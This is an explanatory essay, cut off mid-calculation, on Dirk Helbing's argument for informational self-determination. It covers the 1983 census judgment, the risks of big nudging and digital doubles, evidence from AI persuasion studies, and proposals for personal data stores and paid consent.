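# Dirk Helbing on informational self-determination and control of personal data

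## Who is Dirk Helbing, and what does he mean by informational self-determination?

Dirk Helbing (born 1965) is a German physicist and professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university. He is known for his models of pedestrian crowds and road traffic. Since 2013 he has argued that people should control the data that companies and governments hold about them. He calls this informational self-determination, meaning a person's power to decide who may use which of their personal data, and for what purpose. German scholars had already used the term in a 1971 report to their government, and since 1983 it has named a constitutional right in Germany. Helbing extended the idea to the models that others can build of a person from the data.

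### From crowds to data

Helbing studied physics in Göttingen in the 1980s. In a February 2020 interview with Manuela Lenzen for the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study, he traced his turn to social science to a death in Göttingen. Police had chased left-wing activists with tear gas, and a woman fleeing with gas in her eyes ran into a car and died. Helbing felt that everyone was talking past each other in the public discussions that followed, and he thought a scholar should define the terms and then build models. His first models treated pedestrians like a gas or a fluid. They led to the social force model, in which a destination attracts each simulated pedestrian while walls and other people repel them. From 2000 he ran an institute of transport and economics in Dresden, where he worked on traffic lights that adjust to local traffic without a central plan. He moved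 to Zurich in 2007.

There he led FuturICT, a bid for about €1 billion of European Union research money. Its core was to be a "Living Earth Simulator", a computing system that would model economies, governments, epidemics and cultural trends from huge streams of data. The bid lost in the final round, but a smaller successor project won European funding from 2017. The Complexity Science Hub's profile *Dirk Helbing* lists the digital society, smart cities and digital democracy as his current subjects.

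In *FuturICT*, van den Hoven, Helbing and colleagues (2012) argued that people who run complex systems are responsible for obtaining the knowledge they need to run them well. Twenty-one people had died in a crush at the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, and research on crowds could help organisers design safer events. They conceded that the FuturICT project's own research could undermine privacy, and proposed privacy by design, which means building privacy protections into the technology. A camera system, for instance, could fix in advance who may see which recordings, on what conditions and for how long.

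The paper also explained why privacy deserves protection. Some reasons are familiar, such as identity theft and discrimination. Others relate more closely to Helbing's later work. People need room to present themselves as they see themselves, and to try out ways of living, without others fixing an identity on them. Minorities are where new ideas start, so a society in which everyone feels watched and conforms will produce fewer new ideas. Van den Hoven and colleagues identified informational self-determination as the normative core of data protection law, which implements it by requiring informed consent. They also doubted that a market in personal data would be fair by itself, since consumers often don't know what they are agreeing to or what their data are worth.

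Helbing's tone sharpened in the spring of 2013, shortly before Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of mass surveillance by American and allied intelligence agencies. In *Google as God?*, Helbing (2013) attacked the idea that an institution that knew everything could run society well. Part of his case came from traffic research. Even supercomputers cannot optimise a large city's traffic lights in real time, because the computation required grows explosively with the size of the system, and a society is far harder to optimise. The rest of his case was moral: people who always did what a super-intelligent institution thought right would be like children who never disobey their parents, and would never learn to decide for themselves.

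In the same essay, Helbing also proposed opening large amounts of data to everyone, with compensation for those who produce them, because managing a complex system takes plenty of reliable real-time information. He objected to the concentration of data in a few hands, not to large-scale data itself. The proposal was hard to reconcile with his concern for privacy, and his own reading list opened with two works on how hard it is to make data anonymous. He also had a professional interest in wider access. In the 2020 interview, he complained that companies and intelligence agencies were almost the only bodies with access to the biggest data sets, while scientists who might use them for the public good were shut out. Giving individuals control of their data offered him a compromise between openness and privacy, since people could then share their data with researchers without making them public.

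### The census judgment of 1983

The right has its legal origin in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, usually known as the census judgment. West Germany's parliament had voted unanimously for a full census. Residents would have to state their name, address, date of birth, religious affiliation, main source of income, education, occupation, and how they travelled to work and how long it took. Tenants would also have to state their rent. Anyone who refused faced a fine. Officials could use some of the answers to correct the civil registers, and could pass individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities.

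*Zensus, Digitalisierung und Pfadänderungen im Datenschutz* (Albers, 2024) describes the result as one of the largest protest movements in the history of the Federal Republic, with a boycott campaign and the slogan "my data belong to me". The court received more than a thousand constitutional complaints. According to a later Bundestag paper, the census was planned for 27 April 1983, but the judges suspended it two weeks before.

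No article of the German constitution mentions data, so the judges derived the right from two articles that protect human dignity and the free development of personality. They reasoned that computers can store details about a person indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with other files into a more or less complete profile, whose accuracy and use the person cannot check. People who cannot tell what others know about them cannot plan or decide freely in dealing with those others. If they fear that any unusual behaviour will be kept on file, they will avoid it. A citizen who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home, although the constitution guarantees the right to attend. The court considered this harmful to democracy as well as to the individual, because a democracy relies on citizens who take part.

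The argument rests on plausibility, and the judges state much of it conditionally, saying that people "might" forgo their rights. Uncertainty about what is in a file, and who reads it, is enough to change behaviour, so the argument does not depend on proof that anybody has misused the file.

From this the Federal Constitutional Court derived each person's right to decide, "in principle", whether to reveal personal data and what others may do with them. The qualification matters because the court expressly denied that anyone has absolute control over "their" data, since people develop their personalities among others and information about them also reflects social reality. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest if the restriction is proportionate and a clear statute sets out the purpose. The court gave the state more latitude in collecting statistics, because nobody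 can list every use of a census in advance. In return, the state had to keep the answers confidential and anonymize them as early as possible.

The judges accepted the census questions, subject to extra safeguards, and voided the rules that let officials correct the registers and hand records to other authorities. The Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge* overstates the protesters' victory when it says the court struck down the law as unconstitutional. West Germany held a modified census in 1987.

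The judgment dealt with the state, whereas much of Helbing's criticism concerns companies. In *Die Zukunft von Privatheit und Selbstbestimmung*, Roßnagel and Friedewald (2022) write that the greatest concentration of data power now lies with private internet corporations, whose services people can hardly avoid using. Yet the German right is weaker against companies than against the state. Albers explains that in a 2019 decision on the right to be forgotten, the court held that between private parties there is no general right to determine how others use one's data. Instead, people have a right to influence the context in which others see and use their data, to an extent that depends on the case. Albers finds this sharp contrast with the state unconvincing, because the difficulty lies in how personal information is handled, whoever handles it. Helbing does not distinguish between the state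 and companies in his demand, and in this respect he asks for more than German constitutional law now gives.

### Secrecy, ownership and digital self-determination

Informational self-determination differs from both secrecy and data security. Suppose a woman lets a map application track her location so that it can guide her to work. Her location is no longer secret, but she keeps her informational self-determination if she can allow the company to use the record for directions and forbid it to pass the record to an insurer. She loses that control if the company studies her movements for purposes of its own that she never accepted, even if it protects the record perfectly from outsiders.

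Van den Hoven and colleagues made a similar point about medical records. Many people are glad to have them used to cure diseases but not to decide on a mortgage. Because what matters is how data are used, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to treat any data as insignificant in an age of automatic processing. One location reading reveals little, but a month of readings shows where someone sleeps, which clinic they visit and whether they went to a demonstration.

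Informational self-determination is closer to ownership, which the protesters' slogan invoked. Albers sees property-like thinking in the right itself, because it assigns data to a person as "theirs" and treats every step of processing as an interference that needs either consent or a legal basis. But the right differs from ownership. If the woman commutes with a colleague, the record of her journey is partly a record of his, and it is hard to say which of them owns it. Informational self-determination also gives people a continuing say over the purposes their data is later used for, while an owner who sells a thing outright normally loses any say over it.

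Some writers refuse to describe personal data as a belonging. Greene and Shmueli (2020), in *Beyond Our Behavior*, discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that people *are* their information, so that whoever alters the data alters the person. They object that data, unlike people, can be copied almost without limit, and that on Floridi's view identity theft would amount to kidnapping. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) is closer to Floridi, treating data as manifestations of the person that carry rights, and privacy as a precondition of self-government instead of a commodity. The census judgment does not require data to be either property or part of the person. The woman's location record deserves protection because others can use it to limit her freedom.

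Digital self-determination, a broader idea that Swiss policy has adopted, holds that people and groups should be able to steer their digital lives, including by sharing data on terms they accept. For example, commuters in a town might together let the bus company analyse their movements, on condition that it publishes the results and deletes the raw records. The Living Library's *Operationalizing Digital Self-Determination* presents the principle as a response to the limits of consent and data ownership, neither of which does enough to address the gap in knowledge and power between individuals and data holders. The principle's meaning remains unsettled, and the Universität zu Köln's *Was bedeutet digitale Selbstbestimmung heute?* (2026) announced a research project on 2 December 2026 that will study how people use, negotiate and change the central terms.

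### Helbing's wording over time

Helbing has not always separated these ideas. In July 2013, amid the surveillance revelations, he demanded alternatives to a "surveillance society" in *From Technology-Driven Society to Socially Oriented Technology* (Helbing, 2013). He feared that if people could no longer trust their phones and computers, they would switch them off or behave like secret agents, using encrypted messages, multiple identities and false trails. One of his remedies was the "self-determined use of personal data", which he described in terms of property. He argued that people should own their data, with the right to "possess, access, use and dispose" of it, and should share in the profits. He was building on the World Economic Forum's call for a "New Deal on Data", which treated personal data chiefly as an economic resource whose benefits should be divided more fairly.

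By 2019, Helbing had led the writing of the Digital Manifesto, a joint appeal to protect democratic values, and the justification for informational self-determination had changed. *A Platform for Informational Self-Determination*, a January 2019 post on FuturICT's blog, described it as a human right that follows from human dignity, which is close to how the German court derived it. The aim had also grown from control over data to control over "our digital doubles".

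In the 2020 interview, Helbing described a double as a computer model that is fed surveillance data about a person until it behaves much as that person does. The operator then experiments on the model to find out which information would make it change an opinion, vote for a party or buy a product, and applies the result to the person. He asserted that such a model exists for basically each of us, but didn't point to a particular system. Whatever its factual basis, the claim changes what informational self-determination has to cover. The woman with the phone disclosed where she had been, but the model also infers where she will probably go on Friday and which message would send her somewhere else. The judges of 1983 already worried about personality profiles, and a double is a profile that others can also experiment on. A right to decide only what to disclose would not cover what the model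 infers, so Helbing's version depends on the other half of the court's formula, the power to decide how data are used.

The economic side remained in a fuller formula that FuturICT (2019) published in October 2019. People would decide who may use what data, for what purpose, for how long and at what price, with a payment whenever somebody uses new data. Although a price fits awkwardly with a right grounded in dignity, the two are compatible if the money buys only a limited permission and never the right itself. The formula limits the permission by purpose and period, whereas ownership in the 2013 sense included the power to dispose of the data and had no such limits built in.

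In the interview a few months later, Helbing argued that dignity implies informational self-determination, which means more than ticking a box to accept terms of use that one does not really agree with. He wanted the data to go to a personal mailbox controlled by the individual, and small firms and research institutions could also request access to it.

His concern with models of people led him to examine models of whole societies. In *Digital Twins*, Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo (2022) acknowledged that such models have countless useful applications, from health to climate policy, but focused on their limits and ethical problems. They thought someone could conceivably use such a system to maximise "planetary health" while changing human behaviour to suit whoever controls the system. The Living Earth Simulator would have been a model on that scale, and Helbing had wanted its knowledge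 to be a public good.

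## Why does he think that control of personal data protects people from manipulation?

Helbing's answer is an argument about manipulation that he worked out in 2015. In April of that year, Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, wrote that data collectors held about 3,000 to 5,000 records on more or less every person in the industrialised world. He thought these records were enough to map how each person thinks and feels. His argument has five steps:

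1. Personal data allow companies and governments to build a model of each person.
2. The model predicts what that person will choose.
3. Whoever can predict a person's choices can tailor information to change them, without the person noticing.
4. People whom others steer in this way are no longer fully responsible for what they do, and they stop forming the independent judgments that democracy needs.
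5. So people must control who uses their data, and for what purpose.

Helbing thought manipulative technologies were probably the most dangerous of those he discussed, because people might not notice attempts to manipulate them. He thought that if a manipulated person makes a bad decision, the manipulator is probably to blame. He also expected people who are constantly steered to become worse at solving problems for themselves.

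For the conclusion to follow, this kind of influence must also depend on personal data. If a generic message works just as well, people who keep their data private are no safer.

### The Nature commentary and the Digital Manifesto

That November, Helbing took the argument to a wider public in *Build digital democracy*, a commentary in *Nature* written with his ETH colleague Evangelos Pournaras. They started from information overload. People who can't read everything need filters, and whoever builds the filters decides what they see. Helbing and Pournaras wrote that algorithms already determine many choices that people consider their own, and called this "remote control". Their alternative, according to ETH Zurich's *The battle for informational self-determination* (2015), was a society in which information technology helps everyone make better decisions.

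The Digital Manifesto also appeared in 2015, in the German magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft. Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) reprinted its list of demands in *Eine Strategie für das digitale Zeitalter* under the names of all nine authors: Helbing, the economist Bruno Frey, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the geneticist Ernst Hafen, the historian of science Michael Hagner, the software entrepreneur Yvonne Hofstetter, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, the computer scientist Roberto Zicari and the governance scholar Andrej Zwitter.

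The Manifesto's main target was big nudging. Nudging means influencing people's choices by changing how the options are presented, without forbidding any of them. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts the fruit at eye level. Big nudging uses large amounts of personal data to tailor nudges to each individual across a whole population. The English version, *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* in Scientific American, warned that a government could nudge undecided voters towards itself and that outsiders would find this hard to detect. It conceded that manipulative technologies are "only partly effective". As evidence, it cited experiments that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had run on their users. Those experiments show that companies try to influence people without asking them, but not that anyone can swing an election this way.

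They also criticized the "citizen score", a single number that they expected China to assign to every citizen. It would determine access to loans, jobs and travel visas, and would fall if a person's friends misbehaved. China's social credit system has since developed mainly into a patchwork of blacklists and compliance records, with point schemes in some cities, rather than one national number. The worry about such scores doesn't depend on China, though. A score works in the open, unlike a nudge, so people know that someone is rating them and behave accordingly. Scoring depends on personal data much more than persuasion does, because nobody can score a person without records of what that person did.

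The Manifesto demanded that anyone who collects data about a person automatically send a copy to that person's data store, through which the person would control how the data are used. Unauthorised use would be a punishable offence. It also called for people to choose and configure their own search and recommendation algorithms, and for scientific institutions to act as trustees for data and algorithms that are currently outside democratic control.

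Helbing added his own text on big nudging, arguing that it would fail even when used with good intentions. He wrote that sixty percent of results in psychology could not be reproduced, and that far too little was known to pick the right measure for each individual. This is in tension with his alarm about manipulation, because if psychologists know too little to nudge a particular woman towards better health, a political party presumably knows too little to nudge her reliably towards its candidate. The best reply on his behalf is that a manipulator doesn't need to understand anybody. A party can try a thousand versions of a message on millions of people and keep whichever works, and in a close election a very small average effect is enough.

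Helbing objected to influence that other people switch on and direct towards goals they have set, but he did not object to all influence. His contribution to the Manifesto accepted the example of satellite navigation, which Richard Thaler, the economist who helped to invent nudging, liked to give as a model of a good nudge. The driver switches the device on, sets the destination and may ignore the advice.

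### How well do the predictions work?

In the April 2015 paper, Helbing wrote that predictions of individual behaviour "seem to work pretty well, in more than 90% of all cases". He gave no source for the figure and did not say what the cases were. He had just mentioned Recorded Future and Palantir, two companies that analyse data for clients, but he reported no test of their products.

A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the task was. For example, if 95 of every 100 visitors to an online shop leave without buying anything, a program that predicts "will not buy" for every visitor is right 95% of the time without using any information about them.

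The 90% figure deserves no weight in his argument, because the same paper contains good reasons to doubt it. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, had made poor predictions, partly because advertisements changed what people searched for and Google changed its algorithms. Helbing also warned of meaningless patterns and unrepresentative data, and wrote that programs that sort people into "good" and "bad" risks often have significant error rates.

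Controlling what someone does takes more than predicting it accurately. A dealer may know that a man will buy a car on Saturday without knowing what would make him buy a different one. To steer him, the dealer needs to know how he would respond to various offers, and that requires experiments on him or on people like him.

Bad predictions can still do harm. Helbing mentioned banks that had terminated loans because the borrower's neighbours had missed their payments. He took this to show that people who lose control of their personal data also lose control of their lives. It is an odd example, because the damaging data belonged to the neighbours, so a borrower with full control over her own data would still have lost the loan. Some of his other recommendations would have helped her more: a right to challenge the results of an analysis, compensation for unjustified disadvantages, and checks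 that data analysis doesn't bypass anti-discrimination laws.

He also worried that accurate surveillance would be used to punish ordinary mistakes. The paper reproduces a 40-franc fine that the Zurich police sent him in 2007 because his car, driven by someone else, had exceeded the speed limit by 1 km/h. He argued that people would stop experimenting if data made it possible to punish every slip, and that societies need experiments to adapt.

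### Does influence make crowds less wise?

Helbing's claim about democracy rests on the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many independent guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses. He argued that elections and markets will produce more mistakes if influence makes people's judgments less independent. He cited an experiment he had helped design.

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich and divided them into twelve sessions of twelve. Each student answered six factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland or the number of murders there in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. Between rounds, the students saw no information about the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everybody's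 estimates for the remaining two. The experimenters paid them for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

The crowd was wise at first, if its guesses were averaged the right way. A few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary mean for Switzerland's population density up to 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. The geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight, was 132.

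Once the students could see others' estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth more often lay towards the edge of the range of estimates, which made the group a less reliable guide for an outsider. The students also became more confident without good reason.

These are real costs, but "undermine" is a strong word for them. In a footnote, Lorenz and colleagues report that the collective error fell slightly under social influence. A theorem that they use explains why lost diversity need not make the average worse:

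(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

A crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their guesses, measured as variance. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130, their average is 105. The crowd's squared error is therefore 25, which is the average individual error of 650 minus the diversity of 625. If both people then change their guesses to 105, diversity falls to zero and the average individual error falls to 25, so the crowd's error is still 25.

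Later research found that influence can even help. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments, including the Zurich one, with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. They asked whether a crowd does better when everyone has equal influence or when a few people have more, and found that it depends on the first guesses. When these include a few wild overestimates, as they often do, some concentration of influence tends to improve the result because it limits how much the overestimates distort the average. When the guesses are spread more evenly around their middle, equal influence works better. The researchers conclude that no single pattern of influence is best in all contexts.

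Neither study included a manipulator. The participants saw honest estimates from people who wanted to be right, whereas Helbing is concerned about somebody who wants them to reach a particular answer. The theorem supports him better on this point than the experiment does. Suppose a campaign pushes both guesses up by 30, to 110 and 160. The two people disagree as much as before, but their average is now 135 and the crowd's squared error has risen from 25 to 1,225. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. The danger to collective judgment is therefore a shared error, which a campaign can produce with or without data about individuals. Elections also depend on values, and when people disagree about values, there is no true number to measure the crowd against.

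### Persuasion with and without personal data

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested how much personal data add to persuasion. They had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Some opponents received a short profile listing the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without the profile, it had no clear advantage over humans.

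That result supports Helbing's view, but a much larger study points the other way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the average shift in opinion. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and they also got more of their facts wrong.

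The British study is better evidence of what personal data add, because it was much larger and varied the methods of persuasion separately. It suggests that a company or party can persuade people effectively while knowing almost nothing about them. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both experiments, so the size of the effects may have changed.

Helbing could answer that he was writing about influence that people fail to notice. According to the Manifesto, manipulation stays unnoticed only if the suggestions fit each individual closely enough. The experiments didn't test such influence, since the participants knew somebody was arguing with them. The experiments also measured the effect of one conversation, not of a feed that selects what a person reads for years.

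Control of personal data can still protect people in several ways. A gambling company that can't buy records of people's debts and late-night browsing can't pick out the addicts, even if its advertisement would have worked on them anyway. A campaign without voter profiles has more trouble telling different groups contradictory things without them finding out. And a lender or insurer can't penalise a customer for behaviour it has no record of. In these cases the data are used to choose whom to target, and the experiments on wording aren't relevant to that.

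However, control of stored data does little against a chatbot that learns about people while they talk to it. It would also have done little to hinder the profiling in the GPT-4 experiment, which used information that many people share freely. Other remedies in the April 2015 paper look more useful against persuasion itself. Helbing wanted advertisers and governments to label their attempts at manipulation, much as medicines carry warnings of side effects. He also wanted people to have a free way to opt out and enough independent sources of information. He admitted that the labels might not be enough, because large-scale manipulation could still cause dangerous herding.

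### Digital doubles

Helbing's later work moved from profiles to digital doubles, models of individuals that an operator could use to test messages before sending them. In a 2022 chapter, Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo call it "highly doubtful" that anyone could ever create an identical digital twin of a person, however much data they had.

Some of their reasons concern measurement. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so the model must infer it from actions, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms, and people sometimes pretend. Much of what people care about, such as trust, dignity and love, may never have an adequate measure. Other reasons concern how people's behavior varies. People learn, which changes how they decide. A hungry person looks for food but wants something else an hour later. The same woman follows different norms as a manager, a mother and a friend.

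An inaccurate double is also dangerous. Institutions find it more efficient to deal with data than with people, so Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo fear that institutions would give the double more authority than the person it represents. If the two disagreed, the system would follow the double, even if somebody had hacked the double. They mention a proposal for a "post-choice, post-voting society", in which computers would work out what citizens want from data about their opinions. They would prefer software that offers people several good options. If one route takes 102 minutes and a more scenic one takes 103, nobody should force a driver to take the first.

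This gives Helbing a second argument for control of personal data, one that doesn't depend on the doubtful claims about prediction. People need protection from an accurate digital double because others can use it to steer them, but they also need it when the double is inaccurate, since others may believe it.

In recent tests, real doubles fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered a long social survey as each participant would. The model matched about 69% of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the doubles were about 85% as accurate as the participants at reproducing those answers.

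Doubles did worse in harder tests. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, built doubles from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared the doubles' answers with those people's own in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Better models may since have narrowed the gap. Still, a double that does well on familiar survey questions may do badly at predicting a reaction to something new, which is what a manipulator would want it for.

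In both studies the volunteers supplied the material themselves, so neither tested Helbing's assertion that a double built from surveillance data exists for basically everyone. Companies do hold profiles that predict clicks and purchases, but these are far more limited than a model that behaves much as the person does.

### Data from the body and brain

Helbing has since extended the argument from people's behaviour to their bodies. In March 2024, he and Marcello Ienca, an ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, wrote about the merging of digital technology with neuroscience, genetics and nanotechnology in *Internet of Bodies* (Helbing and Ienca 2024). They expect nanoparticles, which are at most 100 nanometres across, to read out large amounts of data about bodily functions. This could help doctors detect diseases early. They argue that it could also make it possible to read and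 influence thoughts and feelings from outside, perhaps more effectively than big nudging.

Some of this technology already exists. Digital pills record whether a patient has taken a medicine. Electrodes in the brain reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and doctors use magnetic stimulation to treat depression. Security researchers have reported that attackers could hack pacemakers and some brain interfaces. All of these devices produce or depend on sensitive data, so the argument that patients should control those data doesn't depend on speculation.

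The remote control of thoughts by nanoparticles is conjecture. Helbing and Ienca write that it "cannot be ruled out" that military applications already exist, but this is not evidence that they do. They say that one technique, stimulating genetically modified nerve cells with light, is apparently already being implemented, and cite the same German publication they use for a 2015 statement that researchers were looking into it. They call it certain that people will be able to use these technologies against humans long before the medical applications work well, but give no support for this prediction.

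Helbing covered similar ground in *Who is Messing with Your Digital Twin?*, a TEDx talk at the Geneva Graduate Institute. According to the talk's published summary, nanotechnology, AI and quantum technologies might together lead to a new level of surveillance. TED, which licenses such events, attached a note saying that the talk represents "the speaker's personal views and interpretation of technology and surveillance". TED didn't call any particular claim false, but it did caution viewers against taking the talk as settled science.

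The ten proposals that Helbing and Ienca refer readers to, from an academic paper published that February, are more sober. Several deal with physical safety and war. Regulators should test how nanomaterials in the body interact with radiation as well as whether they are poisonous, and the particles should degrade within a reasonable time. Governments should check the new technologies against the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and military uses against the Geneva rules on weapons. Courts should punish hacking a body or mind at least as severely as hacking computer infrastructure.

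Helbing and Ienca also want an ethical framework based on the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 principles that made voluntary consent a condition of experiments on humans. They call for mental privacy and "neurorights" where existing law falls short, special protection for vulnerable groups, and open public debate about the rules. They propose new institutions because they don't fully trust any existing body to handle the threats.

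Helbing and Ienca also want the law to protect a person's digital twin at least as well as it protects that person's image, and they call for platforms that put informational self-determination into practice.

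## How would his data platform work, and would a market in consent give people control?

Helbing described such a platform in two short texts from 2019. Companies and devices would send all the data they collect about a person to that person's data mailbox. Anyone who wanted to use the data would have to accept the person's terms about what it could be used for, for how long and at what price. Because few people want to make such decisions all day, an AI assistant on the person's own device would make most of them. In the January text, FuturICT wrote that the assistant would learn the person's privacy preferences and which companies and institutions the person trusts, and would set permissions accordingly. The person could always change them.

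Helbing expected companies to compete for trust, because people would give little data to a company with a bad reputation. Small firms, charities and researchers could also apply for access, and he thought many people might grant it by default. In the October text, *Digital Revolution at a Critical Point* (Helbing, 2019), he added that the platform could save energy, since companies would not each need to collect the same data. In an undated interview with Christoph Widmer for the telecoms company Swisscom, he suggested that companies might also publish what they learn from data, in anonymised form and after a delay, much as inventors disclose their inventions in patents.

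Helbing would allow government agencies and scientific institutions to run statistics on the data. He doesn't say whether people could refuse, and he doesn't propose safeguards like those the census judgment required for statistics.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a health app wants a woman's location records for November, to work out how much she walks. On Helbing's platform, the request might go like this:

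1. Her phone and her map application send her location records to her mailbox.
2. The health company asks for the November records. It states its purpose, asks to keep the records for 30 days and offers two francs.
3. Her assistant compares the request with her earlier choices. She usually lets health apps use such data but always refuses insurers, so the assistant proposes to accept if the company promises not to pass the records on.
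4. She agrees, or changes the terms, for example by releasing one week instead of a month.
5. The company pays and receives the records.

Helbing doesn't explain what happens once the company has a copy, which is when she is most likely to lose control. The mailbox can't delete that copy after 30 days or stop an employee from selling it. Even a company that deletes the records may keep what it inferred from them, such as that she visits a clinic every Tuesday. The Digital Manifesto proposed making unauthorised use a punishable offence, but somebody would first have to discover it, and the woman can't see inside the company's computers.

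Helbing also does not say who would run the mailboxes, who would pay for them or how buyers and sellers would agree on a price. It is unclear whether the map company may keep its own copy of her location. If it may, it has little reason to ask her for access; otherwise, it needs her permission to look up a record it has just created.

### Answers instead of data

Engineers at MIT had already partly solved the copying problem with openPDS, a personal data store that gives companies answers instead of raw data (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014). The health company would send a small program to the woman's store. Before installing it, she would see which data it reads and examples of the answers it returns. The program would run in a sealed-off part of the store, calculate that she walks 4.2 kilometres a day, and send back only that number.

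This protects her far better than removing her name from the records, because four approximate places and times can be enough to identify one person in the movement records of millions. The 30-day limit also matters less, since the company never had the records.

A company can learn too much by asking many questions. If an app asks every hour which district a user is in, the answers form a record of the user's movements, and several apps can pool their answers. De Montjoye and colleagues suggested looking for unusual patterns of questions, adding random errors to the answers, and refusing risky questions, although a refusal can also reveal something. They had no automatic way to check that a program does only what its developer promises.

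De Montjoye and colleagues tested the personal data store in two field studies. One used phones to monitor people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, and a comparison group, for a month. The other involved 70 young parents in and around Trento, Italy. A focus group from the mental health study rated its comfort with the data collection at 4 out of 5 on average. So the system can run, and some people accept it, but neither study included a market or a hostile app. De Montjoye and colleagues also noted that users wait for services that work with the store, while services wait for users. A law requiring every data collector to send a copy to the person's store, as Helbing demands, would solve half of this problem, because services could no longer wait for users.

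Helbing's own projects began with sensors. FuturICT's 2011 plan included a "planetary nervous system" that would measure the state of the world through phones and other devices. The plan already listed user control and small payments as ways to get people to contribute. Alex Pentland, a co-author of openPDS, helped Helbing and others develop the idea in *A planetary nervous system for social mining and collective awareness* (Giannotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2013). By the time of *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems* (2015), the system had become a "Citizen Web" that might, for example, help dissolve traffic jams. Helbing's group at ETH turned part of this into Nervousnet, a phone app that let users choose which sensor readings to record and share. Giving users control over these readings is the easier part of the problem because the data start out on their own phones, and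 Nervousnet couldn't retrieve what a bank or a shop had recorded about them.

### Can an assistant consent for someone?

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, argues that people cannot protect their privacy by managing it themselves, because too many organisations hold their data and nobody can foresee how the data will be combined. Helbing's platform would give people many more decisions to make. If fifty services each ask for four kinds of data, a person has 200 permissions to set, each with a purpose, a period and a price. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who constantly see consent notices on websites stop paying attention to them.

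Helbing's answer is the assistant, which has become much more realistic since 2019 because AI systems can now read every privacy policy a person encounters. But it would be of little use if companies could ignore the wishes it expresses, and earlier attempts to automate refusal failed partly for that reason. Do Not Track let a browser tell every website that its user declined tracking. Few browsers adopted it properly, and nothing forced websites to obey. Kyi and colleagues point out that its successor, Global Privacy Control, is missing from Chrome and Safari.

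A good assistant also needs a great deal of information about its owner, so it contains a digital double of her. Even her privacy settings reveal something about her. Evangelos Pournaras, Helbing's co-author on the *Nature* commentary, gives the example in *Decentralization in Digital Societies* (2020) of someone who chooses which friends may see a photograph. The choice shows the social network whom that person trusts. Helbing was therefore right to want the assistant on the owner's own device, and it should send out only its decisions.

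Default settings are a harder problem for Helbing. People tend to leave them alone, so whoever sets them decides much of what the population shares. An assistant that tailors defaults to each person in a whole population comes close to the big nudging he opposes. He could reply that it resembles satellite navigation, a nudge he accepts, but the comparison holds only if the assistant serves only its user. An advertising company that gave assistants away would have a strong incentive to treat unclear preferences as permission to share data. It would be safer to let people choose among independent suppliers, and to have the assistant refuse the request or ask the user when it is unsure.

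### What happens when companies pay?

Pournaras and two researchers from Helbing's department tested paid data sharing in Zurich. In *Collective privacy recovery* (Pournaras, Ballandies and colleagues, 2024), participants decided how much sensor data from their phones to share, from nothing to everything, across 64 combinations of four sensors (including location and noise), four types of recipient and four purposes. The researchers recruited 123 people, mostly students, and 89 took part in every phase. Participants first made their choices without a reward. Over the next two days, an app offered each of them up to 15 francs a day for sharing more, on top of a fixed fee of 45 francs. Without their knowledge, it offered higher rewards for the data that each person had described as sensitive.

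Privacy, measured by how little people shared, fell by 44% on the first paid day and by 45.9% on the second. That alone doesn't show a loss of control, since someone who knowingly sells data has made a choice. More worryingly, the participants who went for rewards focused more on the type of data and less on who would receive it and for what purpose, which informational self-determination is supposed to let people decide. Some participants shared little whatever the app offered, while others who had shared little began to share a lot when offered payment.

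These rewards were far higher than a real platform could afford. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in $17.72 per daily user in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rojas (2026), in *A daily scroll through Meta's apps generates $17.72 in quarterly revenue*. That is about 19 cents a day. Most of it also pays for staff, computers and other costs, so profit is a better guide to what users might receive. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) puts the operating profit at $22.88 billion, leaving out a large one-off legal settlement, and the number of daily users at 3.64 billion:

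$22.88 billion ÷ 3.64 billion users = $6.29 per user per quarter

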